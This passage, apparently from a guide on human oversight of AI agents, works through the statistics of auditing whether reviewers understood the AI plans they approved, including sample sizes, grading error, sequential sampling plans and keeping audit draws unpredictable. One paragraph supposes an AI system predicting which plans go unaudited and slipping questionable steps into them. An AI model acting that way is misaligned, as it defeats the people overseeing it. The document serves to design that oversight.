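The ceiling also applies only to approvals that the auditor could have drawn. PCAOB warns that an auditor who samples a company's recorded debts will never find the ones the company left out. Similarly, if reviewers sometimes approve urgent plans over the phone and never log those approvals, an auditor who samples from the log will learn nothing about them, however large the sample. GAO wants auditors to check that the list is complete and to define the period it covers. Both steps would be worthwhile here. The period matters because a clean sample from the first quarter is not direct evidence about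 the second.

A sample can also make good reviewers look worse than they are. FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British standard on audit sampling, distinguishes the risk of overestimating how well a control works from the risk of underestimating it. Suppose the company requires a clean sample of 59 before it will trust its reviewers, and their true failure rate is an excellent 1%. They will produce a clean sample only 55% of the time, and will otherwise fall short because of one or two unlucky draws.

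Drawing a larger sample and allowing a few failures lets more good groups pass without letting more bad ones pass. The company could draw 93 approvals and allow one failure, or draw 124 and allow two. A group with a 5% failure rate would still have at most a 5% chance of passing under either standard, but a group with a 1% failure rate would pass the first 76% of the time and the second 87% of the time. FRC treats failing a good group as a matter of efficiency, since it usually leads only to extra work. In a comprehension audit, it can also lead the company to distrust reviewers who did their job properly, so the company should do the extra audits if it has the resources.

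### When some audits find failures

If the sample contains failures, the 95% confidence ceiling on the failure rate is higher than 3/n, where n is the number of audits. It is about 4.7/n with one failure and 6.3/n with two. These figures come from the same reasoning as the 3. If failures are fairly rare and we expect λ of them in the sample, the chance of seeing none is about e^(−λ), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3.0. The chance of seeing at most one is about e^(−λ) × (1 + λ), which falls to 5% when λ is about 4.7. The same calculation for at most two gives about 6.3.

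| Failures found | Divide this by n | Ceiling with 40 audits | Ceiling with 59 audits | Ceiling with 299 audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 7.5% | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 12% | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 16% | 11% | 2.1% |

If two of 59 audits find failures, the best estimate of the failure rate is 3.4%, with an upper bound of about 11%. A manager who reported only the 3.4% would leave out that the sample is too small to rule out a rate three times as high.

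The PCAOB gives an example with nearly the same numbers. If an auditor finds no lapses in 60 items, the sample may support the conclusion that the true rate is within a tolerable 5%. If the auditor finds two or more, it may not, even though two in 60 is only 3.3%. The example doesn't cover a single lapse, but by the arithmetic above, one lapse in 60 means the true rate could be as high as about 8% at 95% confidence, so it wouldn't support a 5% limit either.

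Estimating the failure rate precisely takes far more audits than detecting that it is high. *How many to sample?*, a paper on monitoring animal welfare, calculates the sample an inspector needs when the true rate of bad outcomes is 5%. At 95% confidence, getting the expected upper limit down to 7.5% requires a sample of 312, and getting it down to 6% requires 1,564. A company with 2,000 approvals would need somewhat fewer because of the finite population correction, but it would still have to audit a large share of them. Quarterly samples of 40 or 59 can show that something has gone badly wrong, but not whether the failure rate has moved from 5% to 4%.

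Some audits will produce no grade because the reviewer was ill, left the company or kept postponing the meeting. Dropping these from the count is risky, since a reviewer who didn't read the plan has the most to gain from missing the meeting. The FRC tells auditors to count an item as a lapse if they can't examine it in any suitable way. They may replace an item only if the test never applied to it, such as a cheque that the client had properly cancelled.

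Counting an audit that never takes place as a failure is harsh as a judgment of the reviewer but sensible for estimating a rate. If 56 of 59 audits are clean and three never take place, counting the three as failures raises the upper limit on the estimated failure rate from 5% to about 13%. The company should report both figures. GAO notes that missing items may not need further work if counting them as lapses wouldn't change the conclusion. Here it would, so the company should try hard to hold the three missing audit meetings.

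### The group and the individual reviewer

Auditors can infer little about any one reviewer from a ceiling on the whole group's failure rate. In the running example, a failure rate of 5% means 100 failures among 2,000 approvals. Each of the ten reviewers might have failed to understand ten plans, or one might have failed to understand 100 of their 200 while the other nine understood all of theirs.

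If the auditors draw six approvals from each reviewer, 60 in all, they have a 98% chance (1 − 0.5⁶) of finding at least one failure by a reviewer who fails half the time. For a reviewer who fails a tenth of the time, the chance is only 47% (1 − 0.9⁶), even though that reviewer approves 20 plans a quarter without understanding them.

If one reviewer passes all six audits, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 39% on their failure rate. The rule of three would give 50%, so it is too inaccurate for samples this small. Six clean audits are enough to rule out a reviewer who hardly ever reads the plans, but not to distinguish a conscientious reviewer from one who skims every fifth plan.

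A simple random draw from all 2,000 approvals makes matters slightly worse, because the number of audits would vary around six per reviewer. Some reviewers would get eight or nine, and any given reviewer would have about a one in twenty chance of getting two or fewer.

The company could also be too quick to blame someone. If all ten reviewers have the same 5% failure rate, each has a 26% chance of failing at least one of six audits, so two or three of them will probably do so. There is also a 28% chance that at least one of the ten will fail two or more, and a manager could easily single out that reviewer as the problem when they are no worse than the rest. A failed audit still shows that the reviewer didn't understand that plan, assuming the grade is right, but it is weak evidence that they are worse than their colleagues.

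To put a 5% ceiling on every reviewer, the company would have to treat each one's 200 approvals as a separate population. GAO requires separate samples in a comparable case, when an organisation's offices run their controls differently. Because 200 is a small population, 51 audits per reviewer would be enough instead of 59. The 510 audits would take 1,530 hours a quarter, about 50% more time than the reviewing.

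The alternative is to combine audits from many quarters. At six audits a quarter, it would take about two and a half years to audit 59 of a reviewer's approvals. By then, the AI system, the plans and the reviewer's habits will all have changed, so an average over the whole period may not describe the reviewer's current work.

### When auditors make mistakes

All these numbers hold only if auditors recognise a comprehension failure when they examine one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising medical trials, advises researchers to ask how thorough the detection methods were whenever a trial reports no harm. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their pilot. If it found no gaps in understanding, the staff might understand their work very well, or the audits might be unable to detect the gaps.

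An examiner can misjudge whether a reviewer understood a plan, and auditing every approval wouldn't remove that risk. Financial auditors call it nonsampling risk. The PCAOB's standard on audit sampling includes a formula for combining the risks in an audit, and the formula assumes that quality controls have made nonsampling risk negligible. That assumption may be nearly justified when an auditor checks whether an invoice has a signature, but it isn't when an examiner questions a reviewer orally.

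If auditors recognise only 70% of the failures they examine (a sensitivity of 70%), the chance that one random audit finds a failure is 0.7 × p instead of p. At a failure rate of 5%, this is 3.5%, so the company needs 85 audits instead of 59 for a 95% chance of detecting at least one failure. With 59 audits, that chance would be 88%, and finding no failures would put the ceiling on the failure rate at about 7%.

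The company won't know its auditors' sensitivity exactly. Given the range of about 55% to 95% from the invented trial in the previous section, it would need between 62 and 108 audits. Average sensitivity can also hide differences between reviewers. A reviewer who bluffs well may get past the auditor every time, and auditing that person more often would help much less than the formula implies.

Auditors distort the calculation more when they wrongly fail reviewers than when they wrongly pass them. With a specificity of 95% and a true failure rate of 5%, 59 audits will produce about two correct failing grades and three false alarms (58% of recorded failures).

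Finding at least one failure, the aim of the first calculation, is now almost no evidence of a problem. 59 audits would produce at least one failing grade 95% of the time even if every reviewer had understood every plan, and 99% of the time if the true failure rate were 5%. A company that took the first failing grade as proof of a problem would therefore report one nearly every quarter, even if all its reviewers understood the plans they approved.

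Having a second auditor check every failing grade, as the previous section recommended, greatly reduces the share that are wrong. If the second auditor overturned nine in ten of the mistaken failing grades and none of the correct ones, only about 12% of the remaining failing grades would be wrong. Real checks won't be that accurate, partly because the second auditor works from a recording of the same questions and answers.

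The company can also correct the total, even if it can't tell which grades are wrong. Auditors record a failure for 70% of the share p who didn't understand and 5% of everyone else. Solving for p gives:

true failure rate = (recorded failure rate − 5%) ÷ (70% − 5%)

Five failing grades in 59 audits is a recorded rate of 8.5%, which corrects to a true rate of 5.3%. Three failing grades would correct to 0.1%, and eight to 13%. Chance alone can easily add or remove two or three failing grades, so the corrected rate is very rough with a sample of this size. It is still better than the uncorrected rate, because it shows that three failing grades in 59 are about what this company should expect if nothing is wrong.

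### When failures cluster

Bodkin and colleagues also assume that failures are independent, but they probably aren't. A reviewer who skims one plan is likely to skim others. The FRC notes that lapses often share a feature, such as a type of transaction, a location or a period of time. Several comprehension failures could similarly come from one confusing approval screen or one busy week.

Clustering does not matter when the auditor samples at random from the whole list, because the draw does not depend on who reviewed each plan. If 100 of the quarter's 2,000 approvals are failures and the auditor draws 59, the chance of drawing at least one failure is the same whether one reviewer made all 100 or ten reviewers made ten each.

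The problem arises when auditors choose reviewers first. Imagine a much larger company with hundreds of reviewers. To simplify scheduling, its auditors pick ten reviewers at random and audit about six approvals from each. If a reviewer's approvals resemble one another, the sixth audit of the same person adds less information than the first audit of somebody new. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of audits by

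1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of audits per reviewer and r measures how similar one reviewer's approvals are. If r is 0, one failure says nothing about the same reviewer's other approvals. If r is 1, each reviewer either always fails or never does. With m = 6 and r = 0.3, the divisor is 2.5, so 59 audits are worth only about 24 independent ones. A clean sample would then put the ceiling at about 12% instead of 5%.

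The 0.3 is invented, since nobody seems to have measured this for people who approve AI plans. It isn't an extreme value, though. It describes a company where 15% of reviewers fail to understand a third of the plans they approve and the rest understand everything, which makes a failure rate of 5% overall. About one time in five, the auditors would happen to choose ten reviewers from the careful majority, and then no number of audits would find a failure. Their overall chance of finding one is 77%, compared with 95% if they had drawn the same number of approvals from the whole list. (Treating the sample as 24 independent audits would suggest 71%, so the formula is only a rough guide to detection.)

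Spreading the audits over more reviewers reduces this loss. If every audit concerns a different reviewer, m is 1 and nothing is lost. The company in the running example has only ten reviewers and can draw from all of their approvals, so the loss doesn't affect its estimate for the quarter. But it can't learn much about reviewers it hasn't hired yet. With r = 0.3, auditing the same ten people would never give more information about future reviewers than about 33 independent audits, even if the auditors examined everything those ten had ever approved.

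### One disastrous approval

Even with perfect grades and no clustering, a sample is bad at finding any particular approval. Suppose one of the quarter's 2,000 approved plans will destroy the company's customer records, and the reviewer approved it without reading it. At a 3% audit rate, the auditors draw 60 approvals and have a 3% chance of drawing this one. If their sensitivity is 70%, they have about a 2% chance of both drawing it and noticing the reviewer's failure. Even then, they would probably be too late, because the audit happens days after the approval.

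The same 60 audits have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure if 100 of the company's 2,000 approvals are failures, because finding any one of the 100 is enough. When only one approval matters, the chance of drawing it equals the share of approvals audited. For a 95% chance, the company would need to audit 1,900 approvals, which would take 5,700 hours.

Sampling can put an upper bound on how often reviewers approve plans they don't understand, but it can't be relied on to catch a single case. Financial auditors face the same problem when a transaction is so large that one error in it would make the accounts misleading. The PCAOB tells them to examine every such transaction instead of sampling. A company could likewise have a second person review every plan that could by itself cause a disaster, before the AI system is allowed to act.

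## Which approvals to draw, and when to draw more

A random sample of 60 approvals has a 97% chance of missing the one plan that destroys the company's customer records. The company therefore has to decide which approvals to always audit, how to sample the rest, and when a reviewer's results justify auditing more of their work.

### Random, stratified and risk-based draws

In a simple random draw, every approval has the same chance of being audited. If the company in the running example draws 60 of its 2,000 approvals, each has a 3% chance. In a stratified draw, the company first sorts approvals into groups and then draws at random within each group. For example, it could draw six approvals from each of its ten reviewers. That also makes 60 audits, but it ensures that every reviewer is audited six times in the quarter, while a simple random draw might audit some only once or twice. The company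 can also group plans by stakes and draw a larger share of those that touch customer data.

In a risk-based draw, auditors pick approvals that show warning signs, such as a reviewer accepting a twenty-step plan in 40 seconds or approving twice as many plans as last month. Bodkin and colleagues suggest looking for further signs in the logs of people's exchanges with AI agents, such as whether anyone questioned the agent or revised its documentation. Nobody has piloted most of these signs. They may also stop working once reviewers learn about them, since a hurried reviewer can leave a plan open on the screen without reading it.

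Risk-based draws find more failures per audit than random draws if the warning signs predict failures. Suppose 25% of approvals with a warning sign are comprehension failures, compared with 5% of all approvals. Twenty audits of approvals with a warning sign would find about five failures, and twenty random audits would find about one.

An auditor who finds five failures in twenty suspicious approvals learns almost nothing about the rest. In a random draw with a 3% chance, each audited approval represents about 33 approvals, including itself. When an auditor picks an approval because it looks odd, nobody can say how many others it represents, because nobody knows what chance the normal-looking approvals had of being picked, and many had none. Under an older version of the PCAOB sampling standard, every item in the population should have an opportunity to be selected.

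### Weighting unequal chances

Approvals don't all need the same chance of being drawn, as long as the company knows each one's chance and none is zero. To estimate the total number of failures, the company divides 1 by the chance of being drawn for each failed approval it finds, then adds up the results.

Suppose 200 of the 2,000 approvals carry a warning sign. The company draws 30 of these at random (a 15% chance each) and 30 of the other 1,800 (a 1 in 60 chance each). It finds six failures among the approvals with a warning sign and one among the others. Each of the six represents 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7, approvals, for a total of 40. The one failure in the other group represents 60. The estimate is therefore 100 failures, or 5% of all approvals. Dividing the seven failures by the 60 audits would give about 12%.

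This design finds more failures than a simple random draw of the same size, but the estimate depends heavily on how many failures happen to be drawn from the larger group. With no failures there, the estimate would have been 2%, and with two it would have been 8%. The ceilings calculated earlier apply only when every approval has the same chance of being drawn, so they hold within each group but not for the weighted total. With one failure in 30, the ceiling for the 1,800 unsuspicious approvals is about 15%.

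Unequal chances can also arise by accident. A company might draw one approval at the end of every working day, which is convenient and gives about 65 audits a quarter. An approval then has a 5% chance of being drawn on a quiet day with 20 approvals, but only a 2% chance on a busy day with 50. Reviewers probably skim more when they are busy, so an unweighted failure rate would be too low.

### Why the two kinds of result need separate reports

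Bodkin and colleagues ask for separate figures for audits that provide coverage and audits that respond to risk factors. Suppose the company's random audits always have a 5% failure rate and its risk-based audits a 30% rate. In one quarter it does 40 random and 20 risk-based audits, and finds eight failures in 60, or 13%. In the next it does 20 random and 40 risk-based audits, and finds 13 in 60, or 22%. A manager who saw only the combined figures would think the reviewers had become much worse, when only the mix of audits had changed.

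Inspections of financial auditors show why a figure that combines risk-based and random picks is hard to interpret. The PCAOB, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies, picks some of their audits for risk and others at random. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026) reports that inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The firms may well have improved a great deal, but the PCAOB chose these audits largely for risk, so the rate could also have fallen because the PCAOB changed what it considered risky or the share it picked at random.

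In its *U.S. Triennial Firms Inspection Data*, which covers smaller firms, the PCAOB warns that the audits it reviews are not a representative sample and that results may not be comparable over time. It also rightly charts deficiency rates by selection method.

Random audits can also show whether the warning signs predict failures. Jeanette Franzel, then a PCAOB board member, said a reliable estimate of a firm's overall deficiency rate could help the regulator assess and improve its risk analysis, according to the finance magazine CFO. The signs are useful if a company finds failures in 25% of the audits prompted by warning signs but only 5% of random ones. If both rates are 5%, the signs aren't helping auditors find failures, and they might as well draw every approval at random.

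Bodkin and colleagues let auditors drop a risk-based case after reading the records, but require a meeting for every random draw. Suppose 40 random audits would find two failures, a rate of 5%. If the auditors skip 20 approvals with reassuring notes and both failures are among the other 20, the measured rate doubles to 10%. Counting the skipped approvals as passes would fix this only if all 20 reviewers had understood their plans. A reviewer who had an AI assistant write a convincing note would be counted as a pass. Risk-based cases aren't used to estimate a failure rate, so skipping a meeting saves two person-hours without distorting an estimate.

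### Plans that nobody can undo

Suppose 40 of the 2,000 plans are irreversible. The company could audit all 40 before execution, which would take 120 hours, and also audit 59 of the other 1,960, chosen at random, which would take 177. The total, 297 hours, is nearly a third of the time reviewers spend on all 2,000 plans.

The company needs to weight the two groups if it wants one overall failure rate. If four of the 40 audits and two of the 59 find failures, the four count as four failures, but the two represent about 66 in the group they were sampled from. The estimate is therefore 70 failures in 2,000 approvals, or 3.5%, compared with an unweighted rate of 6% (six of 99 audits).

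The irreversible group gives little evidence about the rest for another reason. Reviewers will soon learn that every irreversible plan leads to an audit, and will probably read those plans with care. That's good, but the company can't conclude that they read routine plans as carefully.

The audit also depends on correctly identifying which plans are irreversible, because an irreversible plan mislabelled as reversible has only a 3% chance of being audited. Relying on the AI system's description of its plan or on the reviewer's own label seems too risky. It would be better to classify plans by what their steps do, and to treat any plan that deletes data, sends money or contacts customers as irreversible. When auditors examine the 59 plans from the other group, they can check whether any should have been labelled irreversible.

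If the only aim is to stop bad plans, a second reading takes less time than an audit. A second reviewer could read all 40 plans in 20 hours, at 30 minutes each, so the 120 hours would cover six extra readings of every plan. But a second reviewer may also rubber-stamp plans, especially after seeing that a colleague has approved them. An auditor has to study the plan to prepare properly, so an audit includes a second reading and also shows whether the first reviewer understood the plan. A company with few auditors might give all 40 plans a second reading and audit only the most dangerous ones.

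### Before or after the plan runs

An audit before execution can stop the plan. It also happens while the reviewer still remembers the details, and the auditor can't be influenced by how the plan turned out. But the plan has to wait, perhaps for two or three days, and a reviewer who notices the delay can guess the reason and go back to study the plan. This hardly matters for irreversible plans, because everybody expects the audit.

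An audit after execution delays nothing and is easier to keep secret, but the company can only learn about the reviewer from it. The PCAOB mostly works this way. According to its *2026 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors examine completed audits, and when they find a serious problem, the audit firm may have to stop people from relying on a report it has already issued. A company that audits an approval after execution may similarly be able to restore a deleted database if it has a backup.

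For the random sample, auditing afterwards is clearly better, because auditing first would hold up 59 plans a quarter and rarely catch a serious fault. If reviewers fail to understand 5% of the plans they approve, a sample of 59 includes about three such plans. If 2% of those contain a serious fault, as assumed earlier, one with a serious fault appears in the sample about once every four years.

Under the same assumptions, the company would have one seriously faulty irreversible plan every 25 quarters, and would spend 3,000 hours auditing irreversible plans in that time. Spending that long is reasonable to protect every customer's records, but far too much to protect a week's work. By studying the plan themselves, auditors may also catch faults that even a careful reviewer would miss.

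### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

A fixed audit rate spends as much time on a reviewer who understands everything as on one who understands little. Harold Dodge, who worked on quality control in the Bell Telephone system, published a method in 1943 that adjusts the rate to the results. He designed it for factory inspectors. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes its two steps, which an auditor could apply to each reviewer separately:

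1. Audit every approval until i in a row pass.
2. Then audit only a fraction f of approvals, chosen at random. As soon as one fails, return to step 1.

If a reviewer has a constant failure rate p, and one failure doesn't make the next more likely, step 1 lasts on average

u = (1 − (1 − p)ⁱ) ÷ (p × (1 − p)ⁱ)

approvals. Step 2 lasts on average v = 1 ÷ (f × p) approvals, because the auditor examines a fraction f of them and a fraction p of those fail. Over a full cycle of u + v approvals, the auditor examines u + fv. Dividing the second figure by the first and simplifying gives

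average fraction audited = f ÷ (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)ⁱ)

The table shows the results when i is 20 and f is 5%.

| Failure rate | Average length of step 1 (approvals) | Average length of step 2 (approvals) | Average fraction audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22 | 2,000 | 6% |
| 5% | 36 | 400 | 13% |
| 10% | 72 | 200 | 30% |
| 20% | 429 | 100 | 82% |

This plan concentrates audits on the weak reviewers. If nine of the ten reviewers have a failure rate of 1% and the tenth has a rate of 20%, the company does about 273 audits a quarter in the long run, 60% of them on the tenth reviewer's approvals. The company can still estimate its overall failure rate by weighting each result according to whether the approval had a 100% or a 5% chance of being audited.

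However, the formula describes the long run. In simulations by Mayureesawan, it was a very good approximation for production runs of 2,000 items or more, and a reviewer in the running example needs ten quarters to approve that many plans. Every reviewer also starts in step 1, so even if all ten have a failure rate of 1%, the auditors will examine about 16% of approvals in the first quarter rather than 6%. This will take roughly 1,000 hours, about as long as the reviewing itself takes.

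Mistaken grades also cause unnecessary audits. If auditors wrongly fail one in ten approvals where the reviewer understood the plan, a reviewer who understands every plan will seem to have a failure rate of 10%, and the auditors will examine 30% of that person's approvals. Hryniewicz describes a gentler version that Dodge and his colleague Torrey proposed in 1951. After a failure in step 2, the inspector continues sampling and returns to step 1 only if another failure turns up within a set number of inspections. If that number is 20, the auditors will examine 19% of the same reviewer's approvals instead of 30%. Having a second auditor check each failing grade before it counts would help more.

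The workload also jumps whenever a reviewer goes back to step 1. Auditing all 200 of one person's approvals takes 600 hours a quarter, more than one full-time auditor can do. Later statisticians devised sampling plans with several rates, so that inspection falls in stages as good results accumulate. If a reviewer keeps failing, it would make more sense to stop them approving plans than to hire someone to audit all their approvals.

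Dodge's plan was also meant to reduce defects in what left the factory. Inspectors replaced every defective item they found, so with these settings and any constant defect rate, no more than about 7% of outgoing items would be defective on average. Approvals get this protection only if the audit happens before the AI's plan is executed and someone who understands that plan then reviews it again. If the audit happens afterwards, the method only helps auditors decide where to look.

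### When reviewers know which step they are in

The 7% limit assumes that the failure rate stays the same in both steps. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that a limit still exists without this assumption. With i at 20 and f at 5%, that limit is 47.5% by the formula Hryniewicz gives.

A cynical reviewer could reach it by reading 20 plans carefully during step 1 and then approving everything unread. At an audit rate of 5%, the auditor would catch the reviewer after 20 unread plans on average. By then, 19 of the 40 approvals in the cycle would be bad ones that had gone through.

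This worst case is more plausible for reviewers than for a factory, because reviewers can easily tell whether they are being questioned about every approval or about one in twenty. Critics call it hardly realistic because it requires something like an "evil demon" who knows what the inspector is doing and adjusts the quality of the goods to match, which is a fair objection for a factory. Few reviewers would exploit what they know thoroughly enough to produce the worst case, but many might relax a little once the daily questioning stops. Raising f to 20% cuts the worst case to 16%, but the auditors would then examine 23% of the approvals of a reviewer with a 1% failure rate, up from 6%.

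Other plans give a stronger guarantee. Girshick (1948), in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, describes one that the US Census Bureau used to control errors in clerks' coding and punch-card work, which resembles reviewing more than factory production does. To adapt it to approvals, the auditor could examine one random approval from each successive group of 20 until two have failed. If this takes 40 groups or more, the auditor starts again. If it takes fewer, the auditor examines every approval in the groups that follow, until the total reaches 40 groups, before starting again.

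The cynical reviewer would fail the first two audits, and by then 38 of the first 40 approvals would be bad and undetected. The auditor would then check each of the next 760. If the company corrects every failure it finds, at most 38 of the 800 approvals (4.75%) remain bad, however the reviewer behaves. But those 760 audits would take 2,280 hours and cover almost a year of one reviewer's work. Girshick also points out that such a guarantee applies only to the average, so bad approvals can still come in bunches.

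### Wald's sequential test

If the company only wants to decide whether a reviewer is good enough, it can use a test by the statistician Abraham Wald, which Girshick adapted to continuous inspection. The auditor keeps a running score and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough to decide either way.

Suppose the company wants to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 10%, with about a 5% chance of error in each direction. Each failure adds ln(10% ÷ 1%), or 2.30, to the score, and each pass subtracts ln(99% ÷ 90%), or 0.095. The auditor reports a problem when the score reaches ln(95% ÷ 5%), or 2.94, and clears the reviewer when it reaches −2.94.

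Thirty-one passes in a row would clear the reviewer, and two failures within the first 19 audits would indicate a problem. The test takes an average of about 37 audits for a reviewer with a 1% failure rate and 18 for one with a 10% rate, while a fixed sample with the same protection needs 61. At six audits a quarter, even 31 audits take more than a year, so the test is most useful when auditors already have a reason to focus on one reviewer. The company should also allow for grading mistakes when it sets the two rates, or a pass wrongly graded as a failure will count as much as a real failure.

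### Keeping the draw unpredictable

Hryniewicz lists three ways to choose a fraction of items without bias. To check one in 20, an inspector can take every twentieth item, take one at random from each group of 20, or give each item a separate 5% chance of being chosen. Any of these works on a production line, but reviewers can use a pattern in the draws to predict which approvals will be audited.

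If the auditor takes every twentieth approval, a reviewer who notices the pattern can pass every audit by reading only one plan in 20. The failure rate would then be 95%, but the company would announce that it was probably below 5%. Taking one approval at random from each group of 20 is safer, but a reviewer who hears promptly about each audit can skim the rest of the group, on average nearly half the plans in it. If every approval has an independent 5% chance of being audited, reviewers can't use earlier audits to predict the next one.

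Giving each approval a separate chance of being audited makes the workload uneven. At a 3% chance, 2,000 approvals lead to 60 audits on average, but 45 or 75 wouldn't be unusual. Drawing a fixed number at the end of each day avoids this without helping reviewers predict which approvals will be audited, because they have already made that day's decisions.

The company should draw plans for audit only after reviewers have approved them. If it marks plans when they enter the queue, anyone who can read the queue can see the marks, possibly including the AI system that writes the plans. A system that could predict the draw could put a questionable step into a plan that nobody would audit. The company should also keep the draw out of any database that its AI agents can read.

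Secrecy makes it harder to check that the draw was fair, since an auditor could quietly redraw until an easy case came up. A procedure along these lines would solve both problems:

1. Before the quarter starts, the auditor picks a long secret number and publishes a fingerprint of it, a code that nobody can turn back into the number but that anyone can check later.
2. At the end of each day, the company closes the list of approvals and publishes its fingerprint too.
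3. Somebody outside the audit team rolls several dice in front of a witness and records the result.
4. A program combines the secret number, the dice and the list to choose the approvals.
5. At the end of the quarter, the auditor reveals the secret number, and anyone with access to the lists can repeat every draw.

Nobody, including the auditor, can know which approvals the program will choose until the dice are rolled. Only the auditor then learns the selection, and so has time to prepare without warning the reviewer.

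The record would also show whether a manager had removed a favoured colleague from the list. The PCAOB does not let the firms it inspects limit or influence its selections, and a company should not let its managers influence or limit which approvals are audited. Bodkin and colleagues propose that a review board look for gaps in coverage, unexplained differences between the planned and actual number of audits, and changes in how often auditors drop a case without a meeting.

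## What to do when an audit finds a failure

Suppose an auditor samples a plan to move customer records to a new database, and the reviewer can't say which step checks the new copy before the old one is deleted. The company should first decide whether to hold or reverse the plan, because it could do damage within hours, while judging the reviewer fairly may take weeks. The company then has to work out whether the failure is isolated, which earlier approvals to reopen, what caused the failure, and whether the remedy worked.

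### Hold or reverse the plan

If the plan hasn't run yet, the company should hold it and have someone else review it from scratch. The new review takes about 30 minutes, so the company has little reason to wait for a second auditor to confirm the failing grade. Bodkin and colleagues similarly keep the restrictions from a failed audit in force while an appeal is pending.

If the plan has already run, the company should pause whatever depends on it and have the new reviewer look for faults before anyone reverses it. The plan may well be fine, and reversing a sound plan can do harm. For example, restoring last week's copy of the customer database would erase every change customers have made since. Waiting for the new review makes less sense if damage is visibly spreading.

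The company also needs to find out whether a fault has already caused trouble elsewhere. In the fictional Case A, the program could send other teams a model from a broken run, so it must not send any more models until the team has corrected the scoring and shown that it understands the program. The team must also check whether any run that stopped early had already produced a model that other teams received. Otherwise, those teams might keep using a bad model long after the program was fixed.

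### One failure, two failures

One failed audit may reveal little about the reviewer. Suppose 90% of reviewers are careful and fail to understand 2% of the plans they approve, while the other 10% are careless and fail to understand half. The auditors examine six approvals from each reviewer.

A careful reviewer has a 10.8% chance of failing exactly one of the six audits (6 × 0.02 × 0.98⁵). For a careless reviewer the chance is 9.4% (6 × 0.5⁶), since someone who fails half the time will usually fail more than once. Bayes' theorem combines these figures with how common each kind of reviewer is:

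chance that the reviewer is careless = (0.1 × 0.094) ÷ (0.1 × 0.094 + 0.9 × 0.108) = about 9%

If a reviewer has a 10% chance of being careless before any audits, failing the first one raises that chance to 74%. Each pass after that roughly halves the odds, and five passes bring the chance down to 9%. This is slightly lower than before the audits because a careless reviewer would rarely pass five. A manager who reacts to the first failure without waiting for the other five audits could therefore badly misjudge a careful reviewer.

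If the reviewer fails two of the six audits, the chance that they are careless rises to about 82%, because a careful reviewer would fail two only about once in 180 quarters. One failure is a reason to do more audits before judging the reviewer, although the plan still needs action at once. Two failures are a reason to have someone else check that reviewer's approvals while the company looks for the cause.

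A rule that only counted failures would be unfair to reviewers whom auditors check often. Under the same assumptions, a reviewer who fails two of twelve audits has only an 8% chance of being careless.

These results depend heavily on the assumed rates, as the table shows. Each row after the first changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Chance of carelessness after one failure in six | After two failures in six |
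|---|---|---|
| As above | 9% | 82% |
| Careless reviewers fail 20% of the time | 29% | 83% |
| Careful reviewers fail 5% of the time | 4% | 46% |
| Half of all reviewers are careless | 46% | 98% |
| Auditors miss 30% of failures and wrongly fail 5% of understood approvals | 8% | 44% |

The last row shows why the company shouldn't act on two failing grades that nobody has checked. The assumed failure rate also matters. If careless reviewers fail only 20% of the time, two failures in twelve audits mean a 59% chance that the reviewer is careless, instead of 8%. Real reviewers don't fall neatly into two groups, and a company starting a new programme won't know its failure rates. It should try several plausible sets of assumptions before it decides anything about a person, and do more audits if those assumptions lead to different conclusions.

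Six more audits would take 18 hours. The best plans to audit would be a random sample from the last few days before the reviewer heard about the failed audit. The reviewer will still remember these plans, and approved them before expecting extra scrutiny. A reviewer in the running example approves about three plans a day, so three days provide nine to choose from. The drawback is that all of them come from one week, which may have been unusually bad.

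### Extending the search

Financial auditors face a similar decision when they find that a client's staff didn't follow a control. The FRC requires them to investigate the cause of every lapse. They may call a lapse an anomaly, meaning it doesn't represent the rest, only in "extremely rare circumstances" and after extra work has made them highly certain of it.

A manager can nearly always find something special about a failed approval, such as a reviewer with a cold or an unusual plan. The explanation may be true, but similar circumstances affect other approvals too, so the failure should stay in the estimate of the group's failure rate even if the reviewer turns out to be careful.

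When several lapses share a feature, the FRC suggests that auditors may identify every item with that feature and test them all. Suppose three reviewers failed audits on plans they had approved through the same new screen. The company could audit only the approvals made through that screen, which would be quicker and fairer than reopening everything those reviewers had approved.

If the sample doesn't give auditors a reasonable basis for a conclusion, they can enlarge it, test a different control or change their other checks. Under GAO/PCIE's *Financial Audit Manual* (2001), an old edition of the US government's guidance, auditors were to consult a statistician before expanding a sample or continuing to test one that already had too many lapses.

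A company should decide before the first audit when it will draw more approvals and how it will judge the total. Suppose it plans 59 audits and will trust its reviewers only if there are no failures. It finds one, so it audits another 34 approvals and switches to a standard of at most one failure in 93. Either standard alone would let a group of reviewers with a 5% failure rate pass at most 5% of the time. Trying the first and then the second lets that group pass about 7.5% of the time, and each further extension would raise this figure.

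When auditors can't rely on a control as planned, the PCAOB tells them to reconsider how they check the accounts directly. Likewise, a company that can't rely on its approvals should check the plans directly. This also works better than questioning reviewers about old plans, which they may have forgotten.

### Which earlier approvals to reopen

Reopening an approval means having someone else review the plan, without another deep audit. Re-reading the other 194 plans that one reviewer approved during the quarter would take 97 hours at 30 minutes a plan.

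Whether it is worthwhile to reopen the reviewer's other approved plans depends on how many failures the company expects to find. Under the original assumptions in the invented example, a reviewer who failed one of six audits probably misunderstood about 6% of the other plans, or 12 of them. A reviewer who failed two probably misunderstood about 42%, or 81. If 2% of misunderstood plans contain a serious fault, as assumed earlier, the company would need about 400 hours of reading to find each serious fault after one failure, but only 60 after two. It seems reasonable to reopen only selected plans after one failure, and most or all of them after two.

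The company should first recheck plans that haven't finished running, since someone can still stop them. It should then recheck plans that could be doing damage unnoticed, such as a change to how it backs up its data. It should also give early attention to plans that share the feature behind the failure. It can probably skip a plan that renamed some files last month and has caused no trouble since.

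### Finding the cause

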